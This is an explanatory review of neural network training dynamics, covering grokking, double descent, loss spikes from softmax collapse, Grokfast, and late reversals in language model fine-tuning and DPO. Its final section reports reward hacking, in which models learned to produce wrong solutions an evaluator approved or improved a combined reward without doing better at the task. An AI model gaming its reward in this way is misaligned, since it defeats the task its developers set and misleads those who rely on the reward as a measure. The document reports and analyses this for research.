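The preprint *Two Speeds of Learning* analyses grokking and double descent with the same set of measurements. It divides a network into an encoder, which turns an input into a list of internal signals called the representation, and a readout, the final layer, which turns the representation into class scores. A poor prediction can result from a poor representation or from a readout that uses a good representation poorly.

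The preprint relies on three main diagnostics:

- **Linear-probe accuracy.** A probe is a new final layer, trained on the encoder's signals while the encoder stays fixed. Strong weight decay makes it hard for the probe to memorise. If it does better than the network, the readout is at fault.
- **Critical dimension.** This is roughly the smallest number of dimensions to which one can randomly reduce the signals and still have an even chance of separating the classes with flat boundaries. A lower value means a more robust representation.
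- **Train-test kernel alignment gap.** Kernel alignment measures how closely the similarities between examples, as the readout receives them, match the pattern of shared labels. The gap is the alignment on training data minus the alignment on test data. A large gap means that updates to the readout favour the training examples.

In grokking runs on modular addition, permutations and parity, between 5 and 50 per cent of the critical dimension's total fall on test data came while test accuracy was still flat. The alignment gap was typically largest during this plateau and then shrank. Based on these measurements, the preprint claims that the change from lazy to rich training is gradual.

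To study double descent, the preprint tracked a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without weight decay. With no wrong labels, test accuracy did not dip and the diagnostics showed no problems. With 10 per cent wrong labels, accuracy dipped and later recovered. During the dip, probe accuracy stopped improving and the critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse. The probe still did better than the network on correct labels, so the readout was also poor. With 20 per cent wrong labels, the dip was deeper and all these signs were clearer, including a growing alignment gap.

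During the recovery, alignment was higher for the mislabelled training images and their wrong labels than for correctly labelled images. The preprint concludes that the wrong labels had come to dominate the updates to the readout, and describes the late improvement as spurious. This plausibly explains the dip but not the recovery, since there is no obvious reason why a readout driven by wrong labels would do better on test images. A better explanation for the recovery is the late gains that Stern and colleagues observed on difficult, correctly labelled examples.

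### Are grokking and double descent the same phenomenon?

According to Kubo and colleagues, Davies and co-authors attribute both this pattern and grokking to differences in how fast networks learn features, while Borkar attributes them to two processes in stochastic gradient descent that run on different timescales. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that grokking may be an extreme case, in which the fast features reduce the training loss so much that the slow ones take a very long time to develop.

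The simplified student model supports this to some extent. If the fast features carry only noise and the slow ones carry all of the teacher's output, test error rises immediately, from 0.50 to about 0.65, and then falls to 0.20. The student learns nothing useful in the fast phase, much like a network that memorises sums. If the fast features carry part of the answer, test error falls before it rises and falls again, which is double descent. The same model can produce both curves, depending on how much the fast features help on new data.

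Different processes may still cause the two patterns in real networks. In the arithmetic runs, the representation improved throughout the plateau, whereas in the image runs with wrong labels, it deteriorated as test error rose. Three experiments can help to tell these processes apart.

| Experiment | Grokking in arithmetic | Double descent on mislabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Train without wrong labels | The delay remains | The hump disappeared in the ResNet18 runs |
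| Strengthen weight decay moderately | Generalisation usually comes sooner | The second fall can disappear |
| Track the critical dimension while test performance is poor | It falls | It rises |

Weight decay is the least reliable of these tests, because some networks grok without it and very strong decay prevents learning altogether. The third test can be applied without changing the run, and its result can conflict with the usual name for a curve. *Two Speeds of Learning* repeated the experiment by Liu and colleagues in which a network with enlarged initial weights groks MNIST, and found that probe accuracy fell and the critical dimension grew before test accuracy rose. By this measure, the run resembles double descent more than grokking in arithmetic. "Different speeds of learning" is therefore a useful description of the whole family, but too broad to identify the cause in a particular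 run.

### Choosing a stopping point

Early stopping usually ends a run once validation error has not improved for some time, so it tends to select the first minimum. In the student model, that minimum is near step 80, with an error of 0.36. The error does not return to this level until about step 2,300, so even a rule that waits ten times as long as the first descent took would miss the later, better result.

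The second minimum is not always lower than the first. If the slow features accounted for only a tenth of the teacher's output, the error would be 0.19 at the first minimum and 0.20 at the end. Training past the first minimum is most likely to help when much remains to be learned from difficult examples and the network is large enough to learn it. The improvement can take a long time to begin. The largest network of Kubo and colleagues began fitting incorrect labels as well as correct ones after epoch 100, but its test loss did not start to fall again until about epoch 7,000.

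Test error may also never fall again. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that double descent should not appear with suitable regularisation, and note that it is generally absent from studies of how language models and image transformers improve with scale. Those studies mainly compare networks of different sizes, so they are weaker evidence about long runs of a single network.

A practitioner who suspects a second fall can save checkpoints (copies of the network's weights) and continue training for as long as the budget allows. The best checkpoint depends on its use. To correct wrong labels in the training set, the one from the first minimum in test error is better, even if test error later falls further.

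Stern and colleagues use several checkpoints, averaging the final network's class probabilities with those of earlier checkpoints chosen because they correctly classify validation examples that the final network gets wrong. As in Filter-KD, a single student network then learns from the average, so predictions take no more compute than before. On data with wrong labels, this approach ranked first on average among the five they compared. On clean data it came second to an ensemble of separately trained networks, which takes much more compute to train and run.

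## Loss spikes, oscillations and numerical failure late in training

In double descent, test error rises and falls over hundreds or thousands of epochs. Training loss can reverse direction within a few steps, as a single spike or a regular oscillation. Some of these reversals happen because the step size is too large for the curvature of the loss, and others because the computer rounds a small number to zero.

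### Steps that overshoot

Suppose a network has one weight and its loss is ½he². Here e is the distance between the weight and its best value, and h is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes. The slope is he, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

new error = (1 − ηh) × old error

The table starts from an error of 1 and uses η = 0.1.

| Curvature h | Factor per step | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 4 steps |
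|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 15 | −0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| 25 | −1.5 | −1.50 | 2.25 | −3.38 | 5.06 |

At a curvature of h = 5, the weight approaches its best value from one side. At h = 15, every step overshoots, but the weight lands closer each time. At h = 25, it lands further away each time. The weight diverges when the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here.

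The loss depends on the square of the error, so at h = 15 it falls at every step even though the weight swings back and forth. For the loss to rise and then fall under plain gradient descent, the curvature has to change as the weights move. This can happen in a model with two weights, u and v, whose output is uv. The target is 0, so the loss is ½(uv)². The fit is perfect whenever v = 0, and the curvature there is u². Each step multiplies u by 1 − ηv² and v by 1 − ηu².

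| Step | u | v | u² | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.10 | 25.0 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 4.90 | 0.49 | 24.0 | 2.83 |
| 7 | 4.21 | −0.96 | 17.7 | 8.10 |
| 9 | 3.62 | −0.34 | 13.1 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 3.57 | 0.01 | 12.7 | 0.0004 |

The curvature starts above 20, so the oscillations in v grow and the loss rises 65-fold. These large oscillations shrink u, which lowers the curvature, and v then settles at zero. If u starts at 7 instead of 5, the steps diverge.

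Lewkowycz and colleagues (2020) called this pattern the catapult mechanism. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) states that it occurs early in training when the learning rate is large and does not repeat.

A longer-lasting oscillation can develop even when training starts well below the limit. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Under gradient descent on the whole training set, the sharpness tended to rise to 2/η and then stay close to it. The loss no longer fell at every step but kept falling over longer stretches. When they lowered the learning rate, the sharpness rose again to the new, higher limit. They conclude that the oscillation keeps the sharpness from increasing further, so the learning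 rate affects which solutions a network can reach as well as how fast it trains.

*Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reproduces this behaviour with a simple function and explains mathematically why the function's final sharpness is just below 2/η. But in the two-weight model above, the final curvature of 12.7 is far below the limit of 20. The catapult effect explains how a run can survive an overshoot, but not why networks so often end up close to the limit.

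### Examples that pull in opposite directions

The training data can contribute to high curvature. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) attribute many oscillations to opposing signals, which are pairs of groups of unusual training examples that share a strong feature but need different outputs. The network balances the two groups until the curvature becomes too high. The loss then alternates between the groups, rising on one as it falls on the other.

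Suppose half the pictures with a bright blue background show planes, with a target of 1, and the other half show something else, with a target of −1. The background has a strength of 5, and the network multiplies it by a weight w. The average squared-error loss is then

¼(5w − 1)² + ¼(5w + 1)² = ½ + ½ × 25w²

At w = 0, the two groups' gradients cancel, but the average loss still has a curvature of 25, so with η = 0.1 every step multiplies w by −1.5. If w starts at 0.01, then between the fifth and sixth steps the loss on the planes falls from 0.95 to 0.09, while the loss on the other pictures rises from 0.19 to 1.23. These changes mostly cancel, so the average loss rises only from 0.57 to 0.66.

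The network in this example can stop the oscillation by relying less on the background and more on features that distinguish the two groups, such as wings. A lower learning rate would also stop it, but would not give the network a better feature.

### The slingshot cycle

Slingshots are repeated loss spikes that occur after a network has fitted its training data. Thilak and colleagues found them when they repeated the modular division experiment of Power and colleagues with Adam and no weight decay. Training went through a repeating cycle:

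1. The norm of the last layer's weights grows rapidly. Training loss is low, and the network's internal features hardly change.
2. Training loss spikes, and the network misclassifies some training examples again.
3. The features change quickly, the norm levels off and the loss eventually settles.

Held-out accuracy often jumped when the norm stopped growing. The researchers also saw the cycle in image networks and in deep linear networks, with Adam and with RMSProp, a similar method. They did not see it with plain gradient descent. What distinguishes Adam is that it divides by the recent size of the gradient:

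step = η × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. When the gradients stay tiny for a long time, v becomes tiny too, so Adam can still take long steps. For a simplified version of Adam on a quadratic loss, Thilak and colleagues could guarantee convergence only for curvatures below 2ε/η. With η = 0.001, this limit is 0.00002, compared with 2,000 for plain gradient descent.

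In their runs without weight decay, grokking occurred almost only together with slingshots. When they raised ε to 10⁻⁵, both disappeared, and the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps. But the larger ε also slows ordinary learning. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷, Adam's step is about 0.9η with the usual ε and only 0.01η with the larger one. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the network needed the slingshots or just larger steps.

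Other runs show that grokking does not require slingshots. With weight decay, the same transformer generalised about as well but much sooner, without a clear slingshot. Using plain gradient descent, Kumar and colleagues also found late generalisation in networks, and Levi and colleagues found it in linear models.

Slingshots may still help in some cases. In 100 later runs on sparse parity, where the network has to find the three relevant positions in a string of 40 bits, test loss fell more across a slingshot than over equally long stretches without one. Random jumps of the same size lowered it almost as much, and the difference was not statistically significant. Resetting Adam's running averages just before a slingshot made the spike much smaller, which suggests the small denominator in Adam's formula is part of the cause.

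### How rounding removes the gradient

Thilak and colleagues suspected high curvature but acknowledged that they had no satisfactory theory. Later work points to the arithmetic used to compute the loss. In the common 32-bit number format, adding anything smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. This matters when softmax computes the probability of the correct class, which is

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

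The margin m measures how far the correct class's score exceeds the scores of all the other classes combined. Once m is above about 16.6, rounding removes e⁻ᵐ when it is added to 1. The probability becomes exactly 1, and both the loss and the gradient for the correct score become exactly 0. The gradients for the wrong scores do not require this addition, so they remain nonzero.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, an unreviewed preprint, give an example with three classes.

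| Class | Score | Exact gradient | Gradient in standard 32-bit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Wrong | −9 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Wrong | −9 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

Unlike the exact gradients, the computed ones do not add up to zero. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the same failure occurs at a margin of only 5.5, when the correct class has a probability of about 99.6 per cent. In 64-bit arithmetic, it occurs at a margin of 36.7.

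In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this failure softmax collapse and argued that it explains why networks often fail to grok without weight decay. A network that has fitted its training data can still lower its cross-entropy by enlarging its weights. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, for example, increasing every weight by 1 per cent scales up every score by about 3 per cent without changing any answers. Prieto and colleagues call lowering the loss in this way naïve loss minimisation. In their experiments, the updates to the output layers soon aligned closely with the direction that scales up the weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9.

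They trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and counted the examples with a collapsed softmax. Test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began. The collapse began later with 64-bit arithmetic and earlier with less training data. When they trained on 40 per cent of the addition table, it began before test accuracy had improved at all, so the plateau would have looked the same as one that precedes grokking. When they deliberately set the correct class's gradient to zero, generalisation stopped in a very similar way. Further training may therefore achieve nothing once most examples have collapsed.

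### Changing the softmax or the gradient

Prieto and colleagues tested two remedies. StableMax replaces the exponential eˣ in softmax with a function that changes more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

For the scores 9, −9 and −9, StableMax gives the correct class a probability of 10/10.2, about 98 per cent. The loss is 0.02 instead of the 0.00000003 that softmax gives, so the gradient is still useful. With StableMax, networks grokked modular addition, sparse parity and a small MNIST task without weight decay, while their weight norm rose substantially.

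Their other method, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that points along the current weights w:

g⊥ = g − (w · g / w · w) w

If the weights are w = (3, 4) and the gradient is g = (−2, −1), removing the part of g parallel to w leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which turns the weights without directly lengthening them. With this change, networks generalised without first overfitting. In one experiment, test accuracy reached 100 per cent within 400 steps.

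StableMax lets the network keep learning but leaves a delay before it generalises, while ⊥Grad also removes the delay. This difference supports the claim that growing scores slow generalisation before rounding stops it. It also agrees with the *Omnigrok* experiment in which a constant weight norm nearly eliminated the delay. Numerical error may not cause every delay, however, since the linear models of Levi and colleagues show one without using softmax.

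Barron and colleagues keep the ordinary softmax and change only how the computer evaluates it. The standard code computes the correct class's gradient as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1. The corrected code uses the equivalent formula

−e⁻ᵐ / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Here e⁻ᵐ also appears in the numerator, so it is not lost even when the denominator rounds to 1. The table shows average test accuracy on addition modulo 31, with strong weight decay and two values of Adam's constant ε.

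| Loss and number format | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 32-bit | 94.3% | 96.4% |
| Standard, 64-bit | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Corrected, 32-bit | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| StableMax, 32-bit | 97.3% | 95.6% |
| Standard, 32-bit, with gradients forced to sum to zero | 97.9% | 48.9% |

StableMax did not clearly beat the standard loss here, and results with both varied by several points between runs. But these runs used weight decay, and Prieto and colleagues designed StableMax to make grokking possible without it. The last row shows that a smooth loss curve does not mean a remedy works. Forcing the gradients to sum to zero removes the spikes, but after a collapse the correct score gets only 1/31 of the total push on the wrong scores. With the smaller ε, the network stopped learning at less than half the possible accuracy.

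### From collapse to spike

*Grokking or Glitching?*, a 2026 preprint by Liu, Cao and colleagues, explains how softmax collapse can cause spikes, even though it should flatten the loss curve. (Hanqing Liu's group is not the one behind *Omnigrok*.) The last layer has one list of weights per class. Under plain gradient descent, the average of these lists stays constant as long as the gradients for the scores sum to zero. Collapse breaks this condition, and the average drifts away from the average of the network's internal features. This drift pushes the features in the opposite direction, which speeds up the drift, and both grow exponentially.

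Examples close to the boundary between classes move fastest, and the margin of some eventually falls below the limit. Their correct-class gradient then returns abruptly while Adam's denominator is tiny, so the next step is large. For η = 0.001, Hanqing Liu and colleagues estimate that a jump in the typical gradient from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ produces a step of about 0.0004. This matches the size they measured at a spike, compared with about 0.00001 just before it. A step this large, applied to many weights at once, can reduce the network's accuracy to chance.

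The most direct evidence is that the spikes disappeared when the researchers computed the loss in 64-bit arithmetic and left the rest of the network in 32-bit. They also replaced Adam with plain gradient descent after the loss had reached zero, using a learning rate of 100,000 to imitate Adam's largest possible steps. The spike came at about the same epoch, but this time the network never recovered. Adam therefore matters because it allows very long steps and then shortens them.

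Weight decay can also bring examples back below the limit by shrinking the scores. Barron and colleagues calculated that with Adam and weight decay, the margin tends to settle near ln(1/ε). For the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ this is 18.4, just above the 32-bit limit of 16.6, so the collapse comes before the margin can settle. For ε = 10⁻⁷ it is 16.1, below the limit, and standard training settles without spikes.

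### Grokfast: amplifying the steady part of the gradient

If late generalisation comes from a slow, steady movement of the weights, strengthening that movement should shorten the delay. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, treat each weight's gradient as a signal over time and separate its slow changes from its fast ones. At every training step, their method does the following:

1. Compute the gradient g as usual.
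2. Update a running average: new μ = α × old μ + (1 − α) × g.
3. Pass g + λμ to Adam or another optimiser instead of g.

With α = 0.98 and λ = 2, a gradient that stays at 1 becomes 3, while one that alternates between 1 and −1 becomes about ±1.02. The method therefore amplifies steady gradients and barely changes those that reverse sign at every step. Adam largely cancels any change in the gradient's overall size, so with Adam the benefit must come from the new balance between the gradient's steady and fluctuating parts.

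Lee and colleagues obtained their largest speed-up with an earlier version that averages the last 100 gradients. The task was multiplication modulo 97, and they measured the steps until validation accuracy reached 95 per cent.

| Method | Steps | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39,890 | 1 |
| Grokfast from the start | 2,940 | 13.6 |
| Grokfast after the first 500 steps | 1,920 | 20.8 |
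| Grokfast from the start, with weight decay of 0.01 | About 790 | 50.5 |

The 50-fold speed-up comes from combining the filter with weight decay, and the filter alone accounts for a factor of 13.6. Weight decay of this strength made training unstable without the filter, so the two seem to work better together. The 100-gradient version has to store all 100 gradients, and each step takes 2.4 times as long, which reduces the speed-up in running time to about 20-fold. The running-average version needs memory for only one extra copy of the network's weights.

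The method's results depend on λ and the length of the average, which Lee and colleagues chose by a search. Larger values did not always help. When they used only the slow part of the gradient, training became unstable and did not converge, so one cannot discard the fluctuating part as noise.

*Grokfast* also tests its method on the MNIST, film review and molecule tasks from *Omnigrok*, in which enlarged initial weights delay generalisation. On MNIST, the method shortened the delay by a factor of 22 and raised final accuracy from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent. These results show that it can shorten an existing delay, but they are weak evidence that it would speed up ordinary training, where there is usually no such delay.

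### Which oscillations help and which do harm

Training can progress well despite oscillations at the edge of stability, and lowering the learning rate to remove them may only make training slower. Oscillations caused by opposing signals can be a sign that the network relies on a misleading feature. Slingshots are harder to judge because their effect depends on how the run controls the size of the weights.

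Barron and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the network normalises its signals before the output layer and has no weight decay, a spike enlarges the weights in earlier layers without changing the scores. Later steps then change those weights proportionally less, as they would with a lower learning rate, which can help. If weight decay controls the weights, spikes only slow generalisation. Without normalisation or weight decay, a single spike can be destructive. In a network learning a² + b² modulo 97, a spike around step 1,250 cut test accuracy from 61 to 23 per cent, while the same network with the corrected loss reached 85 per cent.

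A jump in test accuracy after a spike is therefore poor evidence that the spike was necessary. Hanqing Liu and colleagues did see accuracy on modular division jump with each spike until it reached 100 per cent after 500,000 training steps. They suggest that the spikes move the network towards solutions that generalise better. But the same kind of network generalises much sooner with weight decay, so deliberately provoking spikes would be a poor way to improve generalisation.

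Computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic can help identify the cause of a spike. Hanqing Liu and colleagues trained a narrow network whose loss spiked early and late in the run. With 64-bit arithmetic, the late spikes disappeared but the early ones remained, which indicates that only the late ones came from rounding.

Rounding can also affect a run without visible spikes. In an image network trained on batches of 256, about half of the examples had collapsed after a million steps. The others kept the gradient from vanishing, so the loss did not spike, but the scores still grew abnormally fast. In a language model with 110 million weights, about 4,000 of the 130,000 words or word fragments in each step had a loss of exactly zero. Higher precision did not slow the growth of its scores. After 100,000 steps, the average score was 183 with a 32-bit loss and 498 with a 64-bit loss. Hanqing Liu and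 colleagues attribute this to the very uneven frequencies of words.

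## Late gains and reversals in language models

Pretraining, the first and longest stage in building a language model, teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. The network sees most texts only once or a few times, so it has little opportunity to memorise them while failing on new ones, as networks did in the arithmetic experiments over thousands of passes. The loss is also an average over many skills, so a model can learn one late without a visible change in the training curve. If one token in 1,000 depends on a certain skill, and the loss on those tokens drops from 2.3 to 0.1, the overall loss falls by only 0.0022. Fine-tuning, the next stage, uses smaller datasets and often several passes, and researchers have documented clearer reversals there.

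### Combining facts in a small transformer

The clearest case of grokking in a language-like task comes from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), in which Wang, Yue and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, with heavy repetition, on artificial facts about 2,000 entities. Single facts resemble "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". Combined facts join two single facts, as in "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The network trained on all the single facts and some of the combined ones, and had to complete the other combinations without writing out the intermediate step.

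The network fitted more than 99 per cent of its training facts after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on new combinations had not exceeded 9.2 per cent. That accuracy came close to 100 per cent only after about 50 times as many steps, or roughly 1,100 passes through the data in this run. This meets the strict definition of grokking, because the training and test questions are of the same kind and the network fitted the training questions long before it could answer the test questions.

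The new skill did not extend to facts that the network had learned but that never appeared in a combination during training. Wang and colleagues had set aside 5 per cent of the single facts in this way, and the network could not combine them with each other even after 2 million steps. By tracing signals through the network, they found that its lower layers look up the first fact and its upper layers the second. Storing a fact in the upper layers helped during training only if the fact came second in some combination, which the set-aside facts never did. The network did generalise to facts of this kind on another task, comparing an attribute of two entities.

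The delay depended on the ratio of combined to single facts. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data. Enlarging the dataset at a constant ratio did not shorten the delay, measured in passes through the data. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence against a critical dataset size, but their explanation is close to the circuit-efficiency account. Memorising requires storing every single and combined fact, while the general method stores each single fact at most twice. At the main run's ratio of 7.2, memorising therefore takes 8.2 stored items per single fact and the general method at most 2, regardless of dataset size. In modular addition, the comparison does depend on dataset size.

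### The search for grokking in pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a similar delay in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. They compared ten evenly spaced checkpoints from its pretraining run. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on questions about mathematics, code, common sense and specialist subjects.

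They report "local grokking" during pretraining, in which performance on a group of questions jumps some time after the loss on related training texts has levelled off. The delay tended to be longer for groups of texts that the model fitted later. They conclude that a single jump across most skills "cannot be found".

The results show that skills arrive at different times, some of them after the loss on related texts has stopped falling, but they do not show a model moving from memorised answers to a general method. A low loss on a text does not show that the model memorised it, because a model can predict a text well from what it has learned elsewhere. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might call this generalisation. They also grouped the test questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them correctly, so each group's accuracy was bound to jump at that checkpoint.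 Finally, they paired questions with training texts by similarity of content, but answering a question is a different task from predicting a text.

The preprint *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) also criticises the study because it has no validation split and because the fine-tuning could have contributed to the gains. Muckatira and colleagues tested models directly on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model is correct if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on about 200 million tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for 2,000 steps.

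They divided the pairs by exposure instead of into a training set and a validation set. A pair counted as exposed if its critical phrase, such as "this sketch" or the incorrect "this sketches", occurred word for word in the training text. The lag in the table is the number of steps between exposed and unexposed pairs reaching 80 per cent accuracy in the 60-million-weight model.

| Pattern | Acceptable and unacceptable example | Lag in steps | Runs with a significant lag |
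|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | this sketch / this sketches | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, verb changed | Paula references / Paula reference | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, noun changed | the students perform / the student perform | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past form | the mushroom went bad / gone bad | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
| "There" with a raising verb | there is soon to be / there is willing to be | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

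As a control, the researchers randomly divided the same pairs 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same. These divisions rarely produced such long lags. The difference in probability between the two sentences generally grew over the same period as accuracy, so the improvement was not an artifact of the accuracy threshold.

This control rules out chance and group size as explanations, but not word frequency. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model learns sooner. A pair also counts as exposed even if its phrase first occurs near the end of the 2,000 steps, after the model has learned to judge the pair correctly. The five patterns were also selected from the benchmark's 67 sets of sentence pairs. Only six sets met the study's criteria, and the sixth showed no lag.

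Muckatira and colleagues call their result an analogue of grokking, which is fair because the lags last a few hundred steps in a run without a long plateau, and the unexposed pairs may follow rules that appeared in many other training sentences. The evidence from pretraining so far suggests that skills spread from familiar to less familiar cases at different speeds. This is consistent with Jeffares and van der Schaar's view that standard grokking has not yet appeared in realistic settings.

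### Responses that become more likely and then less

In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on prompts paired with good responses. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked how this training changes the probability of responses outside the training data. They used 5,000 examples from each of the Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback datasets, and several Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights. Every 25 updates, they measured the log probability of various responses to 500 of the training prompts.

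The trained responses became steadily more likely. Rephrased versions of them, worse answers to the same prompts and even unrelated English sentences became slightly more likely at first, then less likely. Random strings of words became less likely from the start. The same general pattern occurred in all five models.

Ren and Sutherland explain the rise and fall with the decomposition used for zig-zag paths. Training on one response also raises the probability of similar responses, but this effect weakens as the model learns the trained response. Meanwhile, the probabilities of all responses must add up to one, so raising the trained response's probability lowers the others.

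Both effects come from the same gap between prediction and target, so a shrinking gap would weaken them together. A simplified calculation for a single token shows why the balance changes. Let p be the probability of the trained token and k its similarity to another, rare token. Training pulls the rare token's score up by an amount proportional to k(1 − p), and softmax subtracts the average push, which is about p(1 − p). The log probability of the rare token therefore changes in proportion to

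(1 − p)(k − p)

When k = 0.3, the rare token's probability rises until the trained token's probability reaches 30 per cent, then falls. When k is close to zero, as it is for random words, the rare token's probability falls almost from the start.

One kind of response, a good answer to a different training question, kept rising in probability even though it did not fit the prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with facts or phrases from another.

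### The squeezing effect

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. It compares the model with a fixed reference copy, usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The loss is

−log σ(β × margin)

where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and the margin is the change in the preferred response's log probability since the reference copy minus the change in the rejected one's. The loss can fall even if both responses become less likely. If the preferred response drops from −100 to −120 and the rejected one from −100 to −160, the margin grows from 0 to 40.

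Several groups had reported that long DPO training makes even preferred responses less likely, and Ren and Sutherland found the same in their models, sometimes after a brief rise. Almost every response they tracked became less likely, so other responses must have become more likely, because probabilities add up to one. They attribute this to the squeezing effect, which follows from the softmax function.

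Suppose a model chooses among four answers with probabilities pᵢ, and a training step of size η pushes down answer y. The step lowers the score of y by η(1 − p_y) and raises every other answer's score by ηpᵢ, so the answers that are already likely are raised the most. The table shows the exact result for η = 1, first when y is an unlikely answer and then when it is the most likely one.

| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
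|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0% | 69.2% | 45.0% |
| B | 25.0% | 20.3% | 35.9% |
| C | 14.0% | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| D | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by less than one percentage point but raises A's by more than nine, with most of the gain coming from B and C. B, which may be the answer people prefer, loses almost five points even though the step targeted only D. A second such step would reduce B to 14 per cent. Pushing down A instead makes all the other answers more likely.

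For small steps, an answer i other than y gains probability only if

pᵢ > Σpⱼ² − p_y

where the sum runs over all the answers. The threshold is 0.43 when the step pushes down D, so only A gains. It is negative when the step pushes down A, so every other answer gains. The effect is therefore strongest when the model already concentrates its probability on a few answers and the rejected answer is very unlikely. Both conditions are common in DPO, because a fine-tuned model is usually confident and the responses often come from people or other models.

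Ren and Sutherland proved the basic effect for a classifier with fixed features. DPO also trains the model towards the preferred response, which can cancel this effect. If B is preferred and D rejected in exactly the same context, equal and opposite updates raise B's score, lower D's and leave the others unchanged. But two responses no longer share a context after the first token where they differ, so the cancellation is incomplete.

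The experiments support the explanation. Within eight epochs of DPO, the total log probability of the most probable tokens at each position rose from −113 to −63, while other responses became less likely. Longer supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model's predictions more concentrated, led to a steeper decline. The most probable tokens do not necessarily form a good answer, so the effect may also explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

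Their remedy is to include the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning, so that the model is more likely to produce them when the usual DPO training begins. They used two language models to compare the resulting answers with those from the ordinary procedure.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate judged by ChatGPT | Win rate judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
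| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The remedy makes the model slightly worse at first, because it trains on inferior answers, and improves it only after DPO. The size of the benefit varies by judge. Another option is to sample the rejected responses from the model itself, which reduces squeezing because the model gives these responses higher probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that also process images. It attributes the problem to rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability, because DPO often fails to shrink their gradients enough.

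### Reversals in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own responses and a reward determines which become more likely. GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of responses to each prompt, then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. Ren extends his analysis of lowering the probability of responses to GRPO, with a score that identifies harmful tokens before each update. The late reversals reported in 2026, mostly in preprints, seem to have more varied causes.

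In some runs, the reward rises or holds steady while the model gets worse at the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model whose reward came from an evaluator's answers to questions about each response. Accuracy improved strongly, then dropped sharply as the model learned to produce wrong solutions that the evaluator approved. Adding known correct answers for as little as 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the drop.

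*What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, describes a model that earned part of its reward for searching, citing sources and following a format. By step 1,000, the reward was about 0.50, but the share of held-out questions the model answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Training collapsed at step 1,302. The team suspected that responses were hitting the length limit and doubled it, but the collapse recurred, so they blamed the reward.

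A reward that combines two goals can hide a similar reversal. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion weights trained to solve competition mathematics problems and to state its confidence accurately. Its accuracy on the problems peaked early and then declined, while its Brier score, the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, generally improved. A wrong answer scores 0.81 if given with 90 per cent confidence and 0.01 if given with 10 per cent, so a model can improve its Brier score without solving more problems.

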